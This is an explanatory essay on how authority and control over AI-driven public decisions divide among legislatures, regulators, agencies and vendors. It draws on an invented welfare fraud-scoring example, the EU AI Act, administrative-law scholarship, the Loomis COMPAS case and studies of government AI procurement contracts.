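# Formal authority and real-time control over AI-driven decisions

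## What is the gap between authority over AI decisions and control of them?

A gap exists when a body has formal authority over an AI decision but lacks operational control of it. Formal authority is the legal power to set rules for a decision, review it or punish those who make it wrongly. Operational control is the practical ability to see what a running system does, change it and stop it, in time to affect the outcome. Banks, employers, online platforms and public agencies use AI to score borrowers, rank job applicants, remove posts and select benefit claims for investigation. Parliaments, courts and regulators have legal power over many of these decisions, while the companies that build and run the software decide how it behaves from day to day.

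### A fraud score in a welfare office

In an invented example, a national agency in an EU country handles about 10,000 unemployment claims a week. It buys a fraud-scoring system from a vendor, a company that builds or supplies an AI system for another organisation to use. The software runs on the vendor's servers, and the agency's staff reach it through a web page. It scores each claim from 0 to 100. If the score is above 70, the software flags the claim, the payment stops, and a caseworker investigates. The vendor rents a general-purpose language model from a third company, the model developer, to read the payslips and letters that claimants upload.

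Parliament wrote the benefits statute, which sets out who qualifies and requires the agency to investigate suspected fraud. The statute sets no threshold for how suspicious a claim must look before payments stop. The vendor's engineers chose a threshold of 70 after trials with other customers, and the agency's project manager signed the configuration sheet. To change the threshold, the agency has to file a request and wait about a week.

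One night the vendor installs a new version of the scoring model. The threshold stays at 70, but people with several short jobs now score a little higher, and weekly flags rise from 400 to 900. The vendor's engineers watch error rates and response times, and both look normal. Caseworkers notice a longer queue. The agency's managers connect the longer queue with the update three weeks later, when the monthly figures arrive, and by then payments have been stopped on 1,500 more claims than usual.

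To determine who had control of this system, we can ask whether each actor could see what the system was doing, change it, and stop it, and whether they could do so in time.

| Actor | See | Change | Stop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Reports and inquiries | Amend the statute | Ban the practice | A year or more |
| Court | Evidence in the case before it | Overturn a decision | Order the agency to stop | Months to years |
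| Regulator | Documents and logs on request | Order a correction | Order a recall | Weeks to months |
| Agency | Scores, flags and queues, but not the model | The threshold, through the vendor | Tell staff to disregard the flags | Days, once it notices |
| Vendor | The scoring model, but little of what happens to claimants | Directly | Directly | Minutes, once someone reports a fault |
| Model developer | Its own model | The language model | Cut off access | Hours |

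The times, like the agency, are invented, but European law gives some indication of how long the regulator might take. Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, an authority that finds a system in breach must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. That period starts only after the authority has evaluated the system and found the breach. Over those three weeks, another 2,700 payments would be stopped at the new rate, 1,500 more than at the old rate.

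What counts as "in time" depends on the harm. A late payment with interest repairs some of the damage to a claimant, but it doesn't bring back a flat lost over unpaid rent. The questions are about what the agency is able to do rather than what it is entitled to do. Its contract may well let it suspend the system whenever it likes, but that right is of little use if the staff who used to check claims by hand have left.

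No row of the table meets every criterion. The vendor can change or stop the system at once, but its engineers look at error rates, not at whether claimants miss rent payments. The agency hears from claimants but cannot inspect the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split as a general feature of AI supply chains, in which developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, and the organisations using the models often don't know those limitations. Some control has therefore passed from public bodies to companies, and some is now held by nobody.

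One objection to the test is that it puts too much weight on live intervention. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses software agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Its running example is an assistant that sorts a professional's mail, drafts replies and declines minor requests. Watching every message would defeat the purpose of having the assistant, so the paper locates human control in plans, values and role commitments that people settle beforehand. People can exercise control this way, since limits set in advance count as a way of changing the system. But the paper also lists inspection among the places where such control fails, so somebody must still be able to see whether the agent keeps to its limits.

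### Discretion, constraint and accountability

Discretion is room to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. The statute left open how much suspicion justifies stopping a payment, and a default setting determined the threshold.

A constraint is enforceable if someone other than the constrained party can check and impose it. Suppose the contract forbids the vendor to make material changes without notice. The agency can check this only if it can run last month's claims through the new version and compare the flags. It can impose the limit only if the contract provides a remedy that the agency would really use. Without both, the agency has to rely on the vendor to keep its promise.

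In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which need not be formal. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot impose a penalty but secure redress because a parliament can take up their findings. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation. A vendor with admirable published principles may have the virtue without being accountable to any forum.

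In the welfare case, the agency's director answers to a minister, who answers to parliament. The director can explain what the agency did, but not why the scores rose. The vendor's engineers could explain that, but they answer only to the agency, and only on matters the contract covers.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Accountability concerns past conduct, whereas control includes the orders, incentives and rules that direct conduct beforehand. He grants that the two are hard to separate in practice, because people who expect a bad verdict adjust in advance. This is the best reason to think that formal authority can shape a system without direct control of the running software. A vendor that expects a fine, for example, will test its updates more carefully. But this works only if the party expecting the fine also installs the updates.

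### Three forms of the gap

A regulator can fine a bank over its credit-scoring software, but its control is limited, mostly because it works largely from information the bank supplies and largely after the event. Reed and colleagues point to a perverse incentive for firms to monitor their systems less, since close monitoring produces evidence against a firm, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance.

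When a public agency uses a vendor's AI product, the agency holds legal power over the citizen but exercises it through a product it cannot alter. The vendor owes duties under a contract to which the citizen is not a party.

The gap between a deployer and an upstream model provider is harder to see. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions, here the agency. It may have no contract with the company whose language model reads the payslips, and may not know which version is in use. The vendor has a contract, but it too depends on a model that the provider can revise or retire. All three forms of the gap occur together in the welfare case, so anyone investigating a complaint about one stopped payment would have to work through each of them to find the cause.

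### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, assigns most duties to two roles, the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The vendor in the example is therefore the provider, and the agency is the deployer. The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* lists the provider's duties: technical compliance, quality management, documentation, corrective action, and a conformity assessment, which is a check before sale that the provider often carries out itself. According to the European Commission's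 *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it according to those instructions, and suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

The invented system would almost certainly count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes nearly the same example, software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a human case handler. The Commission reasons that the flag itself can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension, no matter who makes the final decision.

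The duty to suspend use is the closest the agency comes to a legal power to switch the system off, and it depends on the agency having a reason to worry, which took three weeks in the example. The duty to keep logs covers only logs "under their control", and with hosted software the vendor may hold many of the logs. An update counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in its first conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. An overnight update that the vendor had planned for therefore falls outside the definition, however much it changes the number of flags. A deployer that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's duties, as the European Commission's *Article 25* page explains, which gives the agency a legal reason not to rework the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026),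 from the Brussels think tank CERRE, records that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these rules in June 2026.

Most of this is not yet in force. Under a 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules for uses such as welfare will apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Article 79 procedure has applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* page. Authorities therefore already have the procedure for ordering a recall, but the high-risk requirements that would most often justify one do not yet apply.

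### Responsibility without control

The division of duties assumes that whoever carries out an activity controls it and can therefore fairly answer for it. Reed and colleagues trace this assumption through data protection, UK financial services, UK platform regulation and the AI Act. A legislature names a responsible firm, which is expected to foresee the risks, put controls in place and explain any failure. This makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control at the same time.

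Supply chains create a gap between authority over AI decisions and control of them. Suppliers withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons, or don't realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when components are combined. For example, a language model might read employment dates slightly differently, and a scoring model might penalise gaps between jobs. Each could pass its own tests, but together they could flag honest people. Agentic AI makes control harder because the user sets only the goal and the software chooses how to pursue it, so its behaviour is hard to predict.

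Reed and colleagues accept that responsibility stays where it was when software only analyses information and a human takes the decision, though they warn that the human may drift into rubber-stamping. On that reading, the welfare agency remains responsible. But payment stops as soon as the system flags a case, before any caseworker opens the file, so the system does more than advise. The argument from supply chains applies fully to an ordinary fraud score like this one, but the argument from unpredictable agents hardly applies.

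Critics of this argument can reply that the law has never required control to assign responsibility. Employers are responsible for what their employees do, even though they don't direct every act. European data protection law holds organisations responsible for the outcome of their data processing, and authorities have refused to accept a machine's autonomy as a defence. Reed and colleagues concede much of this, but they answer that software fails in less familiar ways than staff do. They add that, in practice, a duty to achieve an outcome becomes something like a duty of due diligence, because regulators are more lenient with firms that followed their guidance.

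A better argument for holding the deployer responsible is that liability can push it to obtain control. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource to make sure their suppliers disclose material developments, cooperate with the regulator and open data and premises to inspection. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. The assumption that deployers have control may therefore be false but still encourage them to get it, at least where a regulator specifies what buyers must demand and suppliers want the business. Reed and colleagues expect more resistance over agentic AI, whose failures a supplier can hardly price. They propose regulating suppliers directly and giving reviewers live access to logs, possibly with power to suspend a system. Microsoft funded the research. The proposal to regulate suppliers goes against a supplier's obvious interest,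 although Reed and colleagues also suggest that large AI providers, rather than regulators, might analyse system-wide risks.

### What AI adds to an old problem

All delegation creates some gap between authority and control. Bovens describes the chain in a parliamentary democracy, in which voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to officials, with each delegate meant to account to whoever delegated to them. Writing about committees and civil servants, he also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. He says an organisation's conduct is often "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

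The old arrangement was not transparent either. Two hundred caseworkers each use their own judgment about what looks suspicious, and no minister can inspect that judgment. A software score leaves a record that an auditor with access could rerun, so software could narrow the gap between authority and control for anyone who has that access.

One difference from relying on a contractor's staff is that a vendor can update an AI system remotely. A contractor that wants its staff to treat claimants differently has to retrain them, and people notice. The vendor in the example changed the treatment of every claimant in the country overnight, from outside the agency. Vendors can also update ordinary hosted software this way, but an engineer can usually point to the rule that changed. A statistical model may contain no such rule, and Reed and colleagues note that a language model's explanation of an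 answer has no necessary connection with how the model reached it.

Scale matters because many organisations rent the same few models. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the Financial Conduct Authority quoted by Reed and colleagues, warns that a change to a shared system can affect many firms at once without being visible inside any of them. Five welfare agencies using the same model might each see a modest rise in flags and attribute it to the season. Speed makes every other difficulty worse. If an appeal takes six months to reach a judge, at 900 flags a week more than 23,000 payments will have stopped by then.

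## How does system design take over choices that officials used to make?

In a benefits office without scoring software, each caseworker decides how suspicious a claim must look before payments stop. In the invented welfare agency, the vendor's engineers made that decision for every claimant when they chose a threshold of 70. Scholars of public administration noticed this kind of shift long before agencies bought machine learning systems.

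### From caseworkers to system designers

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described the older arrangement, in which street-level bureaucrats, such as welfare workers and police officers, deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties. Rules never fit every case and time is short, so these workers develop routines. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) quotes Lipsky's conclusion that the workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". As Chang and Brewer (2022) summarise Lipsky's point, senior officials may hold more formal authority, but street-level workers are more likely to affect citizens' lives.

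Bovens and Zouridis describe how officials in the Dutch student grants office lost this discretion. The officials once knew many applicants personally and judged both their talent and their need. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in forms and the software decided. Later, students entered their own data, and the office turned to designing and linking systems.

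The authors call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. At the system level, designers, legal staff and IT experts decide how to define a vague term or which databases to connect, and each decision applies to everyone. For example, the designers of the student finance system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, but an administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the law.

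*Automated Discretion*, a 2020 update by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide some 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The paper argues that IT engineers gained discretion after 2000, and that data analysts, who work out which cases look risky, now have plenty of it too. But it also cites studies in which officials kept some room for judgement, for instance by choosing what to enter into the system. One of those studies concluded that IT had hidden discretion rather than moved it. The theory covers agencies that process huge numbers of cases under detailed rules, and the paper makes no such claim about schools or social work.

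### Rules without rule-making

Under American administrative law, an agency that makes a general rule normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments, while an agency that decides a person's case owes that person notice and a hearing. Someone who cannot contest a policy at a hearing could at least have commented on it when it was proposed. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, without the safeguards of either procedure.

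The argument holds even if programmers act in good faith. They have to translate statutes into code, and they routinely change the substance of a rule as they do so. The changed rule then applies to thousands of people, although nobody proposed it in public and the programmers have no delegated power to make it. Automation can also influence which policies an agency adopts. Citron passes on an account from Massachusetts, where IT specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

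Programmers' discretion is not always "effectively unreviewable", as the summary of a talk by Citron describes it, since a court reviewed and rejected the Dutch travel expenses rule. But that court could compare a stated rule with a statute. Judges have much less to work with when the software has no audit trail, or when its rule was derived from past cases by machine learning.

### Six choices behind a score

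Engineers who use machine learning make many choices that determine the decision rule, even though they don't write it themselves. Several of the examples below come from *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019), a law review article on how American agencies acquire machine learning systems.

Someone has to decide what the software should predict. A welfare agency could ask for deliberate fraud, any overpayment, or only overpayments large enough to be worth recovering. A system that looks for any overpayment will pick out many people who misread a complicated form. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture looked for fraud in food stamp transactions with a single model for the whole country, which treated unusual purchases as suspicious. The department barred several grocery shops that served East African Muslims because of their customers' purchases. A Seattle reporter found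 ordinary explanations for these purchases. Customers without cars shopped together, bought in bulk and ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound.

Designers also choose which data will stand for the thing they want to predict. Nobody can observe every crime, so tools that predict reoffending use new arrests instead. Because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, two people who behave identically can have different chances of arrest. A fraud model trained on past investigations has a similar problem, because its data partly reflect whom investigators used to suspect.

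A third choice is which errors count as worse. Engineers can penalise a missed fraud more heavily than a false alarm, or the other way round. Even if they weight the two equally, they are assuming that an undetected fraud does as much damage as a wrongly stopped rent payment.

The threshold determines which scores lead to action. Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, came with a default confidence threshold of 80%. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union found that, at that setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. A disproportionate number of those members were African-American or Latino. Amazon's guide recommended a threshold of 99% or above for many police uses, so a police force that kept the default applied a much looser standard than Amazon advised.

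The way a score is displayed affects how officials interpret it. A caseworker may react differently to "87", to "high risk" and to "one in seven claims like this turned out to be fraudulent", even if all three describe the same claim. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research on criminal courts which found that sorting scores into categories can make people seem more dangerous than the numbers imply.

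Finally, designers decide what happens if nobody acts. In the invented agency, a flagged payment stops until a caseworker restores it. The agency could instead keep paying until a caseworker found grounds to stop. The scores and threshold would be the same, but the agency rather than the claimant would bear the cost of a long queue. Procedures around the software can also favor one outcome. Some jurisdictions require judges to justify on the record any departure from a risk score, which makes it easier to agree with the software than to disagree.

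### What a looser threshold costs

In this invented example, an agency receives 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and can set its software to either of two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 600 | 800 | +200 |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 200 | −200 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 990 | 4,950 | +3,960 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 38% | 14% | −24 points |

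The looser threshold catches 200 more frauds and flags 3,960 more honest people, or 19.8 for each extra fraud. Loosening the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one fraud is more than 19.8 times the harm of flagging one honest claimant. If the agency saves €2,000 on each fraud it catches, a wrongful flag would have to do less than about €101 of harm. This calculation leaves out the cost of 4,160 additional investigations.

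The strict threshold also implies a value judgement. It is better than flagging nobody if *B* is more than 1.65 times *H*. An agency that chooses the strict threshold over both alternatives is acting as if catching one fraud justified between 1.65 and 19.8 wrongful flags.

Accuracy figures can't determine which threshold to use. The strict threshold classifies 98.6% of claims correctly and the looser one 94.9%, but software that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, because 99% of claims are honest. Statistics can show the available trade-offs, but someone still has to decide how much harm to honest claimants is acceptable.

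Parliament could have set a limit on wrongful flags, or a minister could have approved one in public. But if the welfare agency's project manager signed off the vendor's threshold without seeing how many frauds and honest claimants fell on either side of it, the engineers decided that catching 200 more frauds was worth 3,960 more wrongful flags.

Even an agency that sets its own threshold can choose only among the trade-offs the model allows, and an update to the model can change them. The totals also don't show who the 3,960 people are. If most of them hold several short jobs, the agency has in effect set a policy on casual workers.

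### Policy made through purchasing

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choices like these are public policy, and that American agencies make them through purchasing, often without noticing. Federal law exempts public contracts from the usual requirement to invite comments. Challenges to a purchase usually come from losing bidders, who care about whether the competition was fair rather than about the system's error rates. Buyers look at price, competition and value for money. An agency could use contract terms to reserve some design choices for itself, but only if its staff know those choices exist.

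Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithms and substantial detail about their development. Most of the public bodies had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve or how they would measure success. Records requests are limited evidence, because officials may discuss a choice without writing it down, and some agencies withheld material as trade secrets. But a court or parliament would also find it hard to examine a policy that exists only in a conversation between an official and a vendor.

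Mulligan and Bamberger don't ask agencies to hold a public consultation on every software setting, which would be impractical. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, they would apply two tests that American courts already use. These ask whether the choice limits the agency's future discretion and whether it has legal consequences. A threshold that stops benefit payments meets both tests, while software that sorts an office's internal mail probably meets neither. Publishing the criteria for fraud could help fraudsters, which is a reason to keep some details of the model confidential, but it is a weaker reason to conceal how many honest people the agency is prepared to flag.

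### Gender in a sentencing tool

Mulligan and Bamberger open with the dispute behind *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant's record and interview answers with data on other offenders. COMPAS rates the risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten, and Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

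Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Both sides accepted that the tool took gender into account but disagreed about how. Loomis argued that it counted gender as a risk factor. The state replied that men and women took the same assessment and that the software then compared each person with others of the same gender.

Adding points for being male and ranking people within their own gender could have opposite effects, so a legislature would probably want to debate which to use. If being male adds points, a man will score higher than a woman with the same record. If the software ranks people within their own gender, and men's raw scores are higher on average, the same man will rank lower among men than the woman does among women.

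The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled without establishing which method COMPAS used to account for gender. It held that taking gender into account made the tool more accurate, because men reoffend more often on average, and that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender. Loomis had raised only a due process claim, so the court did not consider whether the tool violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

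The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must include a warning that the maker has kept the weights secret and that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

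Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. Over Abrahamson's dissent, they had also turned down a chance to learn more by refusing to let Northpointe, the vendor that kept the tool's workings secret, submit a brief.

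Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin officials ever deliberated about gender when they acquired COMPAS. In 2017 the US Solicitor General conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question, but advised the US Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear it.

The case is better evidence that judges don't understand how COMPAS produces its scores than that the tool caused harm. The sentencing judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that there would have been no challenge to the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also had the formal authority to exclude COMPAS but decided to restrict its use instead. The court warned judges to be careful, but a judge who doesn't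 know how gender enters a score can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

### The case for automation

Goldsmith and Yang (2025) are more hopeful in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. Traditionally, giving caseworkers more freedom makes their decisions less uniform and harder to audit. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI can ease this trade-off because software handles routine cases, leaving caseworkers more time for difficult ones, and records decisions in a form that managers can check. In their view, AI redistributes discretion between levels of an organisation, and discretion and accountability can increase together.

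The regional government of Valencia in Spain uses software that warns of irregularities in public purchasing, and civil servants evaluate each warning. In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software took over routine eligibility checks for social assistance, and caseworkers spent more time with clients. The software's developers also collected suggestions from caseworkers, so the people who used to exercise the discretion had some say in the design.

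Fixed rules can also protect people from arbitrary officials. The head of the Dutch grants office sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. The car would not have affected a decision made by software. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and staff relied on it too much. A prejudiced caseworker's victims may never find out about each other. A bad rule in software harms more people than one such caseworker, but correcting it once can correct it for everyone.

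The drawback of moving officials' choices into system design is rigidity. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. After a 1990 reform brought in fixed fines and automatic processing, the law no longer allowed such reductions.

Goldsmith and Yang describe their paper as primarily conceptual, and their diagram of discretion and accountability rising together is an illustration not based on measurements. Some of their evidence concerns managers watching front-line staff. Commanders in Brazil's environmental police, for example, can follow officers' work through digital dashboards. This makes the officers more accountable, but not whoever decided what the dashboards should measure. Goldsmith and Yang also accept Mulligan and Bamberger's warning that cities which treat AI as a technical purchase risk handing value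 judgements to designers outside public scrutiny. The two positions are compatible because a caseworker can become more accountable while the person who sets the threshold answers to nobody outside the vendor.

### Evidence that could decide between these views

Goldsmith and Yang call for experiments and for studies of administrative data. One useful experiment would introduce a scoring system in a randomly chosen half of an agency's offices. Experienced reviewers who could not see the scores would examine a random sample of claims from all the offices. The sample would have to include unflagged claims so that missed frauds could be counted. The results would support the case for automation if the offices with the scoring system treated similar claims more alike and fewer honest claimants lost payments.

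Such an experiment would show whether decisions had improved, but not who controlled them. To learn that, researchers would need design records showing who set the threshold, whether that person saw the expected errors on each side, and whether a public official ever changed it. If agencies regularly adjusted their thresholds and defaults after complaints, discretion would have moved within government, much as Goldsmith and Yang suggest. If twenty agencies with very different claimants all kept the vendor's default, it would be hard to believe that each had made its own policy decision. The records study by Brauneis and Goodman points towards this second, more pessimistic possibility, but it mostly found missing documents, which are weaker evidence than a record of who made the choice.

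## How much control do buyers keep over the AI they purchase?

A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract, while it can still take its money elsewhere. The hypothetical welfare agency could have insisted then that its own officials set the fraud threshold and test each update before the vendor installed it. After signing, the agency has only the rights in the contract, often for a long time. Some American state contracts for AI last a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026).

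### From specification to renewal

A large public purchase usually begins with a specification, in which the agency describes what it needs. Vendors then submit competing offers in a tender, officials score them, and the agency signs a contract with the winner. When the contract runs out, the agency either renews it or starts again. If the agency doesn't ask for a right in the specification, it probably won't get that right later, because bidders have little reason to offer it and officials don't award points for it.

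For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments. Five of the cities had no capacity to build AI themselves.

The cities bought AI through the same process as everything else. In one city, a panel gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invited the top three for a demonstration. IT reviewers commonly checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. They didn't usually ask whether it worked on people like the city's residents, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume it does what its programmers intended. One team bought a chatbot and never discussed the possibility of wrong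 answers with the vendor.

Every city had its own standard IT contract, with terms such as minimum security standards and city ownership of the data. Some city employees rejected vendors that worried them, or negotiated changes to reduce a risk. But vendors often didn't disclose basic facts unless asked, and many employees, particularly in smaller cities, didn't know what to ask. Much of what they did know came from sales representatives.

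The cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a system the vendor kept behind a paywall. Problems therefore tended to surface after the city had agreed to pay, and the parties often never renegotiated. Three of the 19 employees regretted how they had negotiated a particular contract. Another city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

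Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. This probably makes the picture too favourable, since a small town is less likely to have a privacy officer or an AI specialist to help negotiate. The sample also contains no vendors, who might explain some of these refusals differently.

### How AI arrives without a tender

Many AI tools never go through a tender. Cities let employees spend up to a certain amount with a government purchasing card, and a procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the limit is meant to sort purchases by risk, based on their price. But price is a poor measure of AI's risk. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which could have used it to improve its models. Palantir,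 a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".

When a purchase falls below the limit, the city accepts the vendor's terms of use without negotiating. An IT director in a large city said the department often couldn't see such purchases until after colleagues had made them. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that another government has signed. This saves months of work, but the city often accepts the existing terms without adding its own.

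The Federation of American Scientists notes that governments now also acquire AI by renewing broader technology contracts that have come to include it. A city that bought case-file storage software in 2021 might find after a renewal that the software also ranks the files by urgency. If officials treat the renewal as routine, they may not ask who decided how the files are ranked.

The largest buyers also get very low prices. The AI company Anthropic offered its Claude models to US federal agencies for $1 per user until the end of October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). A cheap trial can help buyers find out whether a tool is useful, but staff may have built their work around it by the time the price rises.

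Holding a tender for every chatbot subscription would be impractical, but a separate AI review takes less work and can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. Three of the seven cities in the interview study had set one up. One built the review into the online system that handles all its purchases. Another sends even donated software through a central check. These reviews depend on somebody filing a request, so in cities where departments buy for themselves, the reviewers may never hear about a tool.

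### What state contracts contain

In a study for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari collected state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and sorted their provisions by subject. They describe the sample as "thousands" of contracts in one place and as "over 1000" in another. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% addressed transparency, 3.0% cybersecurity, and 2.4% fairness and accountability. If the categories don't overlap, the remaining 12.3% covered other subjects.

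In a contract with 200 provisions, these shares would mean 154 boilerplate clauses, about eleven on transparency, six on cybersecurity and five on fairness and accountability. The percentages don't measure how strong the clauses are, and five could be enough. One sentence that lets the agency test every update gives it more control than twenty sentences about the vendor's commitment to responsible AI.

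The percentages are also averages. Ten contracts with five fairness clauses each would produce the same percentage as one contract with fifty and nine with none, but the second case would be much worse for the people whom those nine systems assess. The percentages also depend on how clauses are categorized, since a standard data security clause could count as boilerplate or as cybersecurity. Boilerplate may still be useful to the buyer, because it may include a right to end the contract or inspect the vendor's records.

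The study is therefore good evidence that states mostly buy AI with the same contract language they use for other purchases, but weaker evidence of how much control they have lost. To measure that loss, researchers would need to count the contracts that include a particular right, such as access to logs, and then check whether any agency had used it. Studying contracts also misses the tools that employees use for free.

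Kim and Kesari recommend that buyers use standard AI clauses, review riskier purchases more closely, and require a fact sheet from the vendor before awarding or renewing a contract. If someone reads the sheet, requiring it at renewal would help with AI features that vendors have added to older software.

### The terms that decide control

An audit right lets the buyer, or someone it appoints, examine the system. Vendors often object that the model is a trade secret, and their concern is legitimate because a competitor that obtained the model could copy years of work. But a buyer can learn a great deal without seeing inside the model. The welfare agency, for example, could test it on old claims whose outcomes its caseworkers already know. With enough test results, a buyer could in principle train an imitation, but the contract can forbid that. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to stop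 customers from testing what they have bought, though it is a reasonable objection to publishing the model's weights.

A confidentiality agreement can let a buyer inspect a model while keeping it secret from the public. An agency bound by one might therefore be unable to explain a score to the claimant it affected. If the agency wants to give reasons, it has to negotiate the right to disclose them as well as the right to see them.

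Notice of an update is useful only if the buyer has time to act on it. Zava (2026) argues in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that private buyers should ask for notice, access to the new model, and the chance to run their own tests on it. With those rights, the welfare agency could have seen the jump in flags before any payments stopped. If it had just received an email on the night of the update, it would have known only that something had changed.

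Logs matter most after a mistake. To repair the damage from the update, the agency would have to find the claimants whom the old version would have left alone, which takes a record of each claim's data, its score and the model version that produced it. The vendor may hold these records, so the contract has to specify how long the vendor keeps them and how quickly it hands them over. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American local governments, has drafted contract terms that require vendors to give governments a way to monitor and audit performance, and to plan for AI incidents and remedy them. Most cities in the interview study planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them.

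Data return and exit terms determine whether the buyer can leave. If leaving costs too much, the buyer is locked in and cannot credibly threaten to leave. Suppose the welfare agency is about to renew for four years, and moving to an equally good rival would cost €1.2 million in data transfer, retraining and running both systems side by side. That averages €300,000 a year, so the vendor can charge up to that much more than the rival each year before the agency gains by leaving. The vendor could instead keep its price down and use its advantage to refuse the agency's request to test updates.

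If the original contract had made the vendor return the data in a standard format and help with the handover, the cost of moving might have been €400,000, and the vendor's advantage only €100,000 a year. Such terms are much easier to get during a tender, when several vendors want the business, than at renewal, when the vendor knows what leaving would cost. Owning the data isn't enough to make moving easy, because a city may own every case file and still lose the settings, corrections and past scores that made the old system usable.

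### Federal purchasing terms in the United States

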